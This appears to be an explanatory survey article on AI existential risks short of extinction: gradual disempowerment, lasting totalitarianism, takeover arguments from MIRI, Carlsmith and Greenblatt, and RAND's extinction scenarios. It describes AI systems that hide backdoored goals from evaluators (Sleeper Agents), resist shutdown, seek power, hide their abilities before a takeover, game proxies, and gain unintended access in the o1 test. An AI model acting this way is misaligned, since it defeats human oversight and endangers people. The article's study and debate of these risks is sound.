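# AI Catastrophes Short of Sudden Extinction: Gradual Disempowerment, Lasting Totalitarianism, Accidental War and Ecological Ruin

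## What counts as an existential catastrophe when people survive

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. Human extinction is plainly one. It would also be an existential catastrophe if everyone survived under bad enough rulers and neither they nor their descendants could ever again change how they were governed, because later generations would lose almost everything they might have chosen, built or put right. Bloom, Pace and colleagues give both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples in *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum.

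Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly worried about a takeover in which AI systems deliberately seize control from humans, usually quickly and usually killing everyone. But AI might ruin the future in other ways. People could gradually lose influence as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and the state. A small group could use AI to establish a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Military AI could start or escalate a war that nobody intended, or AI-driven growth could wreck the environment that people need. Whether these outcomes count as existential catastrophes alongside extinction depends largely on how one defines the term.

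### Bostrom's definition and categories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable disaster, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or leave it alive with its potential "permanently and drastically" reduced.

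Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, along with a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would also fall short of an existential catastrophe, though it might well destroy the cities it hit. He added that "endurable" means only that humanity could recover, not that the harm would be acceptable or minor.

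He then divided existential risks into four kinds. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation with abilities far beyond those of present-day people. In a "shriek", humanity reaches posthumanity but realises only a narrow band of what would be possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have all but disappeared.

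Most of the AI dangers in which people survive resemble risks already in this scheme. Bostrom listed ecological destruction as a possible crunch, because a society that had lost its technology might be unable to recover once it had used up the easily extracted coal, oil and minerals. He classed nuclear war as a bang, but noted that survivors might end up in a crunch instead. Lasting tyranny is a crunch if a world government uses surveillance to put down every revolt and halts progress, and a shriek if a repressive regime already has advanced technology. Bostrom noted that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might found such a regime. Gradual loss of influence to machines looks most like a whimper, although he had in mind evolutionary competition over very long periods.

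In 2013 Bostrom reworked the scheme around "technological maturity", roughly the point where a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. The four categories became human extinction, permanent stagnation before maturity, flawed realisation (maturity reached in a hopelessly bad form) and subsequent ruination (a good start followed by permanent loss). He also revised the definition to refer to potential for *desirable* development, which was an improvement because a civilisation could keep enormous potential for things that nobody should want.

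### Ord's three endpoints

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not intend "humanity" to exclude animals, ecosystems or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*, a point that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* discusses. Losing our potential, he writes, "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". He distinguishes three outcomes that could be locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible (unrecoverable dystopia).

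Ord gave examples of the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster brings down civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers for ever. In the other, which he calls "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes global power and severely restricts everyone's lives.

He further divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, only the rulers do. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one, though limited to one country. An undesired dystopia has no supporters. It can arise when a choice is sensible for each person but disastrous for everybody, as when each consumes a shared resource before the others can. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and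 everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it endures. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants welcome. Bostrom's example is a technologically advanced society that has handed so much over to machines that no conscious being is left to benefit. These last two kinds matter for AI because they could arise without a tyrant, through competition or contentment.

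Ord leaves vague how permanent the loss must be, but in a passage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, he allows for cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains. So someone arguing that a given danger is existential need not prove that recovery is logically impossible.

*Existential risk and existential hope* instead defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most *expected* value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of a good long future before a world dictatorship forms and a 10% chance afterwards, which is the chance that the regime falls. The dictatorship has removed seven-eighths of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if the regime later collapses and everything turns out well. If we define the catastrophe by what is actually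 lost, the regime's collapse would mean that no catastrophe had occurred. The two definitions agree about extinction but can disagree about almost anything that people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions and grants that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to.

### What disempowerment means

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence the outcomes that shape their future. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates several losses that the word can cover, and starts by distinguishing two kinds of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Predictions that AI systems will seek power are mostly about power-to, in the form of money, energy, computing capacity and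 other resources that help with nearly any goal.

Bales then describes three forms of disempowerment:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over someone. A decent basketball coach has power over the players, but uses it with their consent and for their good, and so does not dominate them.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, including the means to get food and shelter, form relationships and do something meaningful.
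- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales shows that humans need not lose power when AI systems gain it, because "power" can mean either domination over others or the ability to do things. Domination requires someone on the losing end, but one person's ability to do things can grow without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and her patients also gain, because healthy people can do more. An argument for disempowerment therefore has to explain how AI systems' gains would reduce human power. AI systems might take resources that people need, reshape the world in ways that suit humans badly, or use their resources to gain power over people, whether to exploit human labour or to stop humans from switching them off.

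How far this would go depends heavily on the systems' goals. A stock-trading program whose goal is to give one piece of advice within the next minute has no use for the whole economy, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might. Systems would have reason to dominate people for labour or security only if they were capable enough to overpower them, but not so capable that human work was worthless and human resistance harmless. Trade might also serve the systems better than force. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we assume very capable systems with unbounded goals, but that the existing arguments for this assumption are speculative.

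Bales's paper is about takeover, but the three forms of loss are just as useful when nobody seizes power. They also clarify the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off while their share of influence shrinks, so they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. Bales imagines an extreme version of the relative case, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity then has a say in almost nothing that happens. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. He also doesn't assume that disempowerment is always bad, since a cruel dictator's loss of control differs greatly from a democracy's.

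Bales's definition of disenfranchisement oddly excludes a world in which a single human dictator decides the course of civilisation. Almost everybody in that world has lost their say, but a human still decides. So a theory of how humans might lose control to AI will not cover the danger that some humans use AI to control the rest.

### Totalitarianism, lock-in and alignment

Totalitarianism is rule by a small group that seeks control over nearly all public and private life. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, it is one kind of autocracy, and totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. Power concentration is a broader idea, in which a small group gains control over most of society's resources or decisions but may not care what people read or say at home. *Stable* totalitarianism would last for many millennia or forever. No regime has come close to that.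 War, resistance and botched successions have typically ended them within decades.

Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or rulers become extremely hard to change for a very long time. It could in principle be good. For example, a world order that prevented war, protected basic rights and left people free to argue about everything else might be worth having for ten thousand years. Non-benign lock-in is a lasting political order that destroys or prevents most of what would make the future good.

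People will disagree about which orders are non-benign. Classical utilitarians, who judge a world by its total happiness, might count even a permanent, worldwide version of the best life now available in rich countries as a dystopia, because so much more happiness was possible, though most people would be delighted with it. The cases that matter most for AI are clearer than this, but calling an order non-benign always depends partly on a view about what is valuable.

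Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what some person or group wants. We always need to specify whose wishes we mean, because a system perfectly aligned with a dictator may be a disaster for everyone else.

### Speed, severity and permanence

Extinction within a week is fast, permanent and as severe as possible, which may be why people tend to conflate speed, severity and permanence. But a catastrophe can have some of these properties without the others. Humanity recovered from the Black Death and the two world wars, severe as they were, and Bostrom calls them "mere ripples" on the scale that concerns him. A comfortable population could instead lose its influence slowly and irreversibly, with little suffering at any one moment.

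Speed causes the most confusion. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as misinformation and political instability weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Read strictly, that would exclude slow processes even when their results are permanent, and slowness seems a poor reason to exclude them. A loss of control that takes fifty years can be as complete as one that takes an afternoon. It may not even need Kasirzadeh's final shock. People would pass the last point at which they could have changed course, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

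The table sets sudden extinction beside the four other routes.

| Route | Speed | Severity for the people alive | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Days to months | Everyone dies | Nobody is left to recover |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years to generations | Anything from comfort without influence to loss of basic needs | People lose every realistic means of regaining influence |
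| Lasting non-benign totalitarianism | A quick coup or a slow consolidation | Repression, possibly mass killing | The regime survives revolts, rivals and its own successions |
| Accidental war | Hours to years | Up to billions of deaths | Survivors cannot rebuild |
| Ecological ruin | Probably decades or more | Hunger and displacement, at worst mass death | Nature no longer supports a complex society |

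Without the conditions in the last column, these are at most global catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the related term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, but it is useful to contrast existential catastrophe with worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover. *Existential catastrophe*, another reference entry, likewise counts a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible.

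Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, turn this into a standard of proof. Their three endpoints are human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. The first two match Ord's. The third differs from his dystopia because it depends on whether people have influence rather than on how much value their world contains, and the Sienickis state that it could coexist with material prosperity. It requires humanity to lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, because people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the arrangement.

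They also separate two ways of arriving at an endpoint. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, let *E* be any of the three endpoints, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity avoids all three given that *C* happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If a war of that scale had a 10% chance of happening, and humanity then had a 95% chance of avoiding every endpoint, the war would add half a percentage point to the total. These figures are illustrative, and the Sienickis give no estimates. Arguments about accidental war and ecological ruin mostly concern the first term, so they depend on *Q* as much as on the chance of disaster. Gradual disempowerment can enter through the second term without any great disaster, so someone who counted only visible catastrophes would miss it.

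Each route therefore needs two arguments, one that the harm would be severe and another that recovery would fail. Evidence for the first does not support the second. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a society's failure to recover by some particular date does not show that it never will; one has to explain what would prevent recovery. A dictatorship of five hundred years would be horrific, but it would not meet this standard if people then freed themselves and went on to a long and good future. Extinction is permanent by definition, so the hard part there is to explain why nobody would survive, given how widely people are scattered and how differently they live.

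## The case that sudden AI takeover is the main danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for two decades. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science, business and war. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly and puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

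The argument has four steps. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win. People would then die, either as a side effect of its actions or because they were a threat to it.

### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs score well. The procedure rewards what the system does, regardless of why it does it.

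MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to spread their genes. The taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Something similar happens in simple AI systems. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts the takeover argument, describes an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

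Testing may not catch bad goals, because a system that planned to misbehave only once it could get away with it would pass any test it recognised as one. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse high office by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. It also cites *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. A model that had received secret instructions in training hid them during evaluations and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment is evidence that testing can miss a hidden goal, but not that ordinary training produces one.

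### Why almost any goal would reward power

MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals tenaciously because solving long, difficult problems requires tenacity. It could do this without anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish has none, yet it defends its pawns, adapts when an opponent spoils its plan and never eases off.

Suppose a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill. The ball is less likely to reach the top if a person blocks the way, or if an engineer shuts the system down or gives it a different goal, so the system has reason to prevent all three. It also has reason to acquire resources that would help. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means.

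Yudkowsky sees early signs of such tenacity in o1, a model that OpenAI was testing in 2024. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he recounts a security exercise in which the model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model looked around the network, found a second fault that gave it control over the test's software, and restarted the program so that it printed the text. The model gained more access than the testers had intended, but it did so to finish the task they had set, so the episode is decent evidence of tenacity but weak evidence of unwanted goals.

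### Why humans would lose

MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI grants that experiments take time however fast one thinks, but replies that fast thinkers could rely, as space probe designers do, on many cheap simulations and few expensive tests. Such an AI could also hide its abilities until it was ready, and prepare several attempts at once, needing only one to work. The takeover would then look sudden even if the preparation had been long.

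Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. A beginner who plays Stockfish can't predict its moves either, but can predict the result. The analogy is only partly convincing, because chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and they start with equal forces. A superintelligence would start with whatever machines and access people had given it. But developers are building these systems to do useful work in the world, so they will probably give them more than a little of both.

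### Carlsmith's more moderate version

One can take the danger seriously without accepting all of this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for those plans.
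2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

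Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, which gave about 5% overall. By May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. His argument requires AI systems that work against the people trying to stop them, unlike nuclear contamination, which he observes is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. It doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, a single dominant system or any deaths.

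He also qualifies the popular analogy that superintelligent AI would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but don't control the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have considerable say in how AI develops.

Thorstad objects to premises 3 and 4. Power may well help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Even an agent that does pursue power may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity, which the takeover argument requires. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping one's options open,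 but Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish this stronger claim either.

Showing that AI systems will be misaligned with their developers' wishes in some respect is not enough either. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. He expects broader training to make wild misreadings of a goal rarer.

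MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. That seems right about the GPT-4o exchange, which a well-meaning system and a deceptive one would handle the same way. But it only removes a reason for optimism. The claim that catastrophic goals are the default, and not just something we can't rule out, depends on the evolutionary analogy holding for systems that people train, inspect and correct. Most of the difference between Carlsmith's figure and MIRI's seems to come from disagreement over whether it holds.

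In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith adds that a system would need an incentive to rebel. Besides being able to plan and caring about the longer term, it must judge seizing power to be better than its alternatives. That depends on how easily it could win and how well people could stop it, so developers could reduce the danger even without perfecting the system's goals.

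### Why slower dangers would matter less

People who accept MIRI's picture prioritize takeover mostly because of timing. MIRI does not rule out smarter-than-human AI within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It doesn't expect progress to pause at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing it better than any human, and AI systems that can do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Societies usually change over decades, so if superintelligence arrives sooner, there will not be time for humans to lose their influence to machines gradually.

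An unaligned superintelligence would also cut short any other catastrophe already under way. A dictator who built one to secure his rule would be disempowered along with his subjects. MIRI thinks no one who built an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would control it ("you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you"), so it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship gets there first.

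Even gradual disempowerment may happen fairly quickly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the process is gradual only compared with the standard takeover scenario.

This reasoning is sound, but it depends on both fast progress and a failure to align superintelligence with anyone's wishes. If developers learn to make AI systems do what they are told, the dictator keeps his regime. One kind of catastrophe may also make another more likely. MIRI itself warns that AI will become increasingly entangled with the economy, which would make it costly to shut down, so a society that had already handed over most of its work to AI would be easier to take over. A war could also break out before any of this happens.

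### RAND's attempt to construct an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied the narrower question of whether AI *could* kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he explains that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

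Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Pathogens were a plausible threat, but killing everyone with them would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought deadlier attacks were probably possible, but that it would be difficult to reach communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

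Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but only if an AI system could have them produced on a vast scale without anyone stopping it.

So the hypothesis didn't quite survive, although Vermeer stresses that each scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. An AI system would have to meet four conditions:

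- It would need to adopt human extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would need to keep going without human support, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The first condition conflicts with MIRI's account, in which nobody has to aim at extinction. MIRI gives three reasons people would die. A superintelligence could use the matter and energy that keep them alive. It would have reason to remove them as rivals, if only because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. And rapid industrial growth could make Earth too hot or too polluted for life within months. RAND's scenarios begin in a world that people still largely run, where an AI system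 has to hide from them. After a successful takeover, it would have no need to hide and no deadline. The study is therefore quite good evidence that killing everyone would be a difficult way to *seize* power, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to people afterwards.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that misaligned AI systems that had seized effectively all power would probably not kill everyone. He agrees with MIRI that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the systems had no motive at all to keep people alive. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually control, so a tiny motive might be enough. The systems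 might care slightly about humans as a by-product of training, or expect to meet aliens who would reward them for keeping humans alive.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that some small motive of this kind would exist. He sees a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing each other and could not afford any delay. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. After further adjustments, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at about 15%. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want people dead and 5% for extinction in the course of the takeover itself, which makes roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed, given a takeover, is:

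0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.5

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing people. He calculates that if it had enclosed the Sun, leaving Earth its sunlight would take about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. But that would help people only if the superintelligence wanted to spare them. The billionaire Bernard Arnault could give you the same fraction of his $170 billion, about $77, but he won't. Trade wouldn't save people either, just as it didn't save horses when cars arrived. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the weaker one may not earn enough to live on.

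The dispute is about whether an AI system would care even slightly about humans. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that humanity would readily spend a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on many things, including treating fictional characters well. He thought minds that form their preferences messily seem likely to have some small concern for the civilisation that made them. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AI systems at war with each other, or too weak to feel secure, might not be able to hold back without endangering themselves.

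Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something *like* humans. He expected such a system to build an optimised imitation of humans, which he would not count as survival. Yudkowsky, in a follow-up Q&A with the podcast *Bankless*, said that caring a tiny amount "is basically the same problem as 100% caring", because a program that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of the Windows 11 code. The book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, describes a system with a faint preference for "free people getting what they want". It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, or grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to end.

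These replies are stronger as arguments that the future would be bad than as arguments that no one would survive. Many slightly wrong kinds of concern for people would ruin human life, but quite a few would leave people alive, and MIRI gives little reason to think those are rare. Greenblatt's percentages are also guesses. One reader of his notes accepted the structure of the argument but estimated the chance that AI systems would care at all at no more than 10–15%.

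Greenblatt doubts that whether a takeover would kill everyone should change what anyone does, since people would lose control of the future in either case. Soares also cares mostly about that future. Another commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so a book whose title says everyone will die needs to be right about that. If Greenblatt is right about the odds, the most likely result of a takeover is that some people survive under systems they can't influence or remove, which could also result from a gradual loss of control.

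## The case that humans could lose control gradually

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. Companies, governments and audiences might hand tasks to machines one by one because the machines did them better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer needed people might slowly stop serving them. The fullest version of this argument appeared in 2025, but it builds on two earlier stories, one by Paul Christiano and one by Andrew Critch, both AI safety researchers.

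### Bad measures and runaway production

Christiano's post *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly check whether you succeeded. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to improve our ability to persuade faster than our ability to inform. Similarly, a drop in reported crimes is easier to measure than a drop in actual crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources.

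People would therefore set AI systems to work on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. Pursuing these proxies would serve people's goals at first but later stop doing so. A police force that has to reduce complaints can prevent crime, but it can also hide its failures and intimidate anyone who complains. For a while people would notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to understand, and fixing it would depend on AI systems that were also pursuing measurable targets. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people would get richer for a time, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

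The second half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get it. Such systems could spread through the economy by being useful. A war or cyberattack could then make many of them fail at once, and people might be unable to recover. People could also lose control quietly, and generals might discover this when their forces didn't obey an order.

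Christiano presented all this as the result of failing at "intent alignment", or building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers were missing that the scenario included robot armies. He also thought the halfway state was unstable, because people whose AI systems were fairly well aligned would use them to build better ones. Christiano agreed that AI control of military force would follow the slow part, perhaps after only a year or so. Christiano's scenario is therefore closer to a takeover that starts slowly than to one in which nobody ever takes over.

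Competition plays a larger role in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its scenario, companies adopt software that automates their managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy plenty of cheap goods.

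Nobody stops the companies, partly because their goods are cheap. Competition law that judges companies by what they do for consumers gives no grounds for acting against them, and countries that regulate strictly lose business to countries that don't. By the time people agree that the companies are not acting in the public's interest, they depend on those companies for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

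Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same. He compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Fixing one AI system or one company might therefore achieve little. The story doesn't quite establish this, though, because its companies have opaque objectives, acquired in training, that don't match what people want. It shows how competition could spread misaligned systems, but not that competition among aligned ones would end as badly.

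### The six claims

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control gradually even if AI systems do not seek power, coordinate with each other or make a sudden leap in ability. They also presented a version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the idea has since reached the general public. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) reports that one researcher described it as "a civilization-scale problem".

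The paper applies the word "alignment" to societies as well as to AI systems. An economy or a government is aligned, in this sense, to the extent that it gives people in general what they want. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape people's future. At present they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they rely on human labour and thought.
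3. If they came to rely less on people, people would find it harder to influence them in either way, and they might drift away from what people want.
4. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. They affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will become disempowered, and may eventually be unable even to stay alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

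The central idea is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers, who can leave or go on strike, and customers, who need wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A song or a religion needs people to listen to it and pass it on. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has to keep enough of them healthy and willing to work and fight.

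If machines did all these things, the selfish reasons for looking after people would disappear. Only goodwill and deliberate control would still protect people, and deliberate control is weaker than it looks because it partly depends on people being needed. A strike, for example, threatens an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much we benefit from being needed because we have never seen a society that didn't need people.

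Being needed has never guaranteed people good treatment. Slave owners needed labour and used violence to get it. The paper acknowledges that societies which relied on people have still seized their property, revoked their rights and committed genocide. It claims only that such societies left people some influence and eventually broke down if they failed to meet basic needs. History supports this claim fairly well. It is harder to say how much of the freedom and comfort of modern life comes from being needed, and how much comes from laws, habits and moral beliefs that might last after people are no longer needed. The argument is less alarming if those laws, habits and beliefs account for a larger share.

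Humans could lose control gradually without anyone intending it. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that each decision to delegate can be reasonable, even though together these decisions weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. Competition also makes it harder to opt out, because people and firms that keep humans in charge may lose out to those that don't.

### The economy

Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers, baristas and many others provide it, mostly for money. The customer has money mostly because she also does something that others will pay for. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour's share of output, by the measure Kulveit and colleagues use, has stayed near 60% for over a century. People are on both sides of most transactions, so the economy mostly makes things that people want.

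Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the sums, but someone has to decide which sums to do. AI may be able to do both. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, run it all night and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human workers. Close human oversight would slow the system down, so firms that insisted on it could lose business. Expecting this change would speed it up, because neither employers nor students want to invest in skills they think a machine will soon have.

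People may feel some of the effects before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that unassisted workers will first have to compete with people working with AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, economically important work could drift away from what people care about while people still do some of it.

Whether people end up relatively or absolutely disempowered depends on two quantities, the size of the economy and labour's share of it. Suppose that output grows from 100 to 1,000:

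| Case | Output | Labour's share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute loss of pay | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

In the middle case, workers earn two-thirds more than before, but their share of income has fallen to a sixth of what it was. If influence over what the economy produces roughly follows share of income, their influence has fallen by about as much. In the last case, their pay has halved, even though the economy is ten times larger. Total pay stays at 60 if workers' share is 6%, and falls below 60 if their share is smaller.

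These figures are illustrative and assume constant prices. If the things people need doubled in price, a total of 100 would buy only what 50 buys now, so workers would be poorer than at the start despite their raise. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a serious possibility because AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains for some necessities if people were no longer important customers. Other things could become very cheap, so people might have endless entertainment in virtual worlds and still struggle to afford a home.

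The decline need not be steady. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If that is right, good wages in the early years would be a poor guide to what comes later.

People could still get income from owning the machines if they lost their pay, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough to keep control. They cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano imagines investors who own very profitable companies on paper, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect. Neither point is conclusive. The aristocrats lost power to other humans, and a group can be overtaken without becoming destitute. But most people own little capital,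 so even if shareholders kept control, power might be concentrated among them and other people might lose influence.

### Culture

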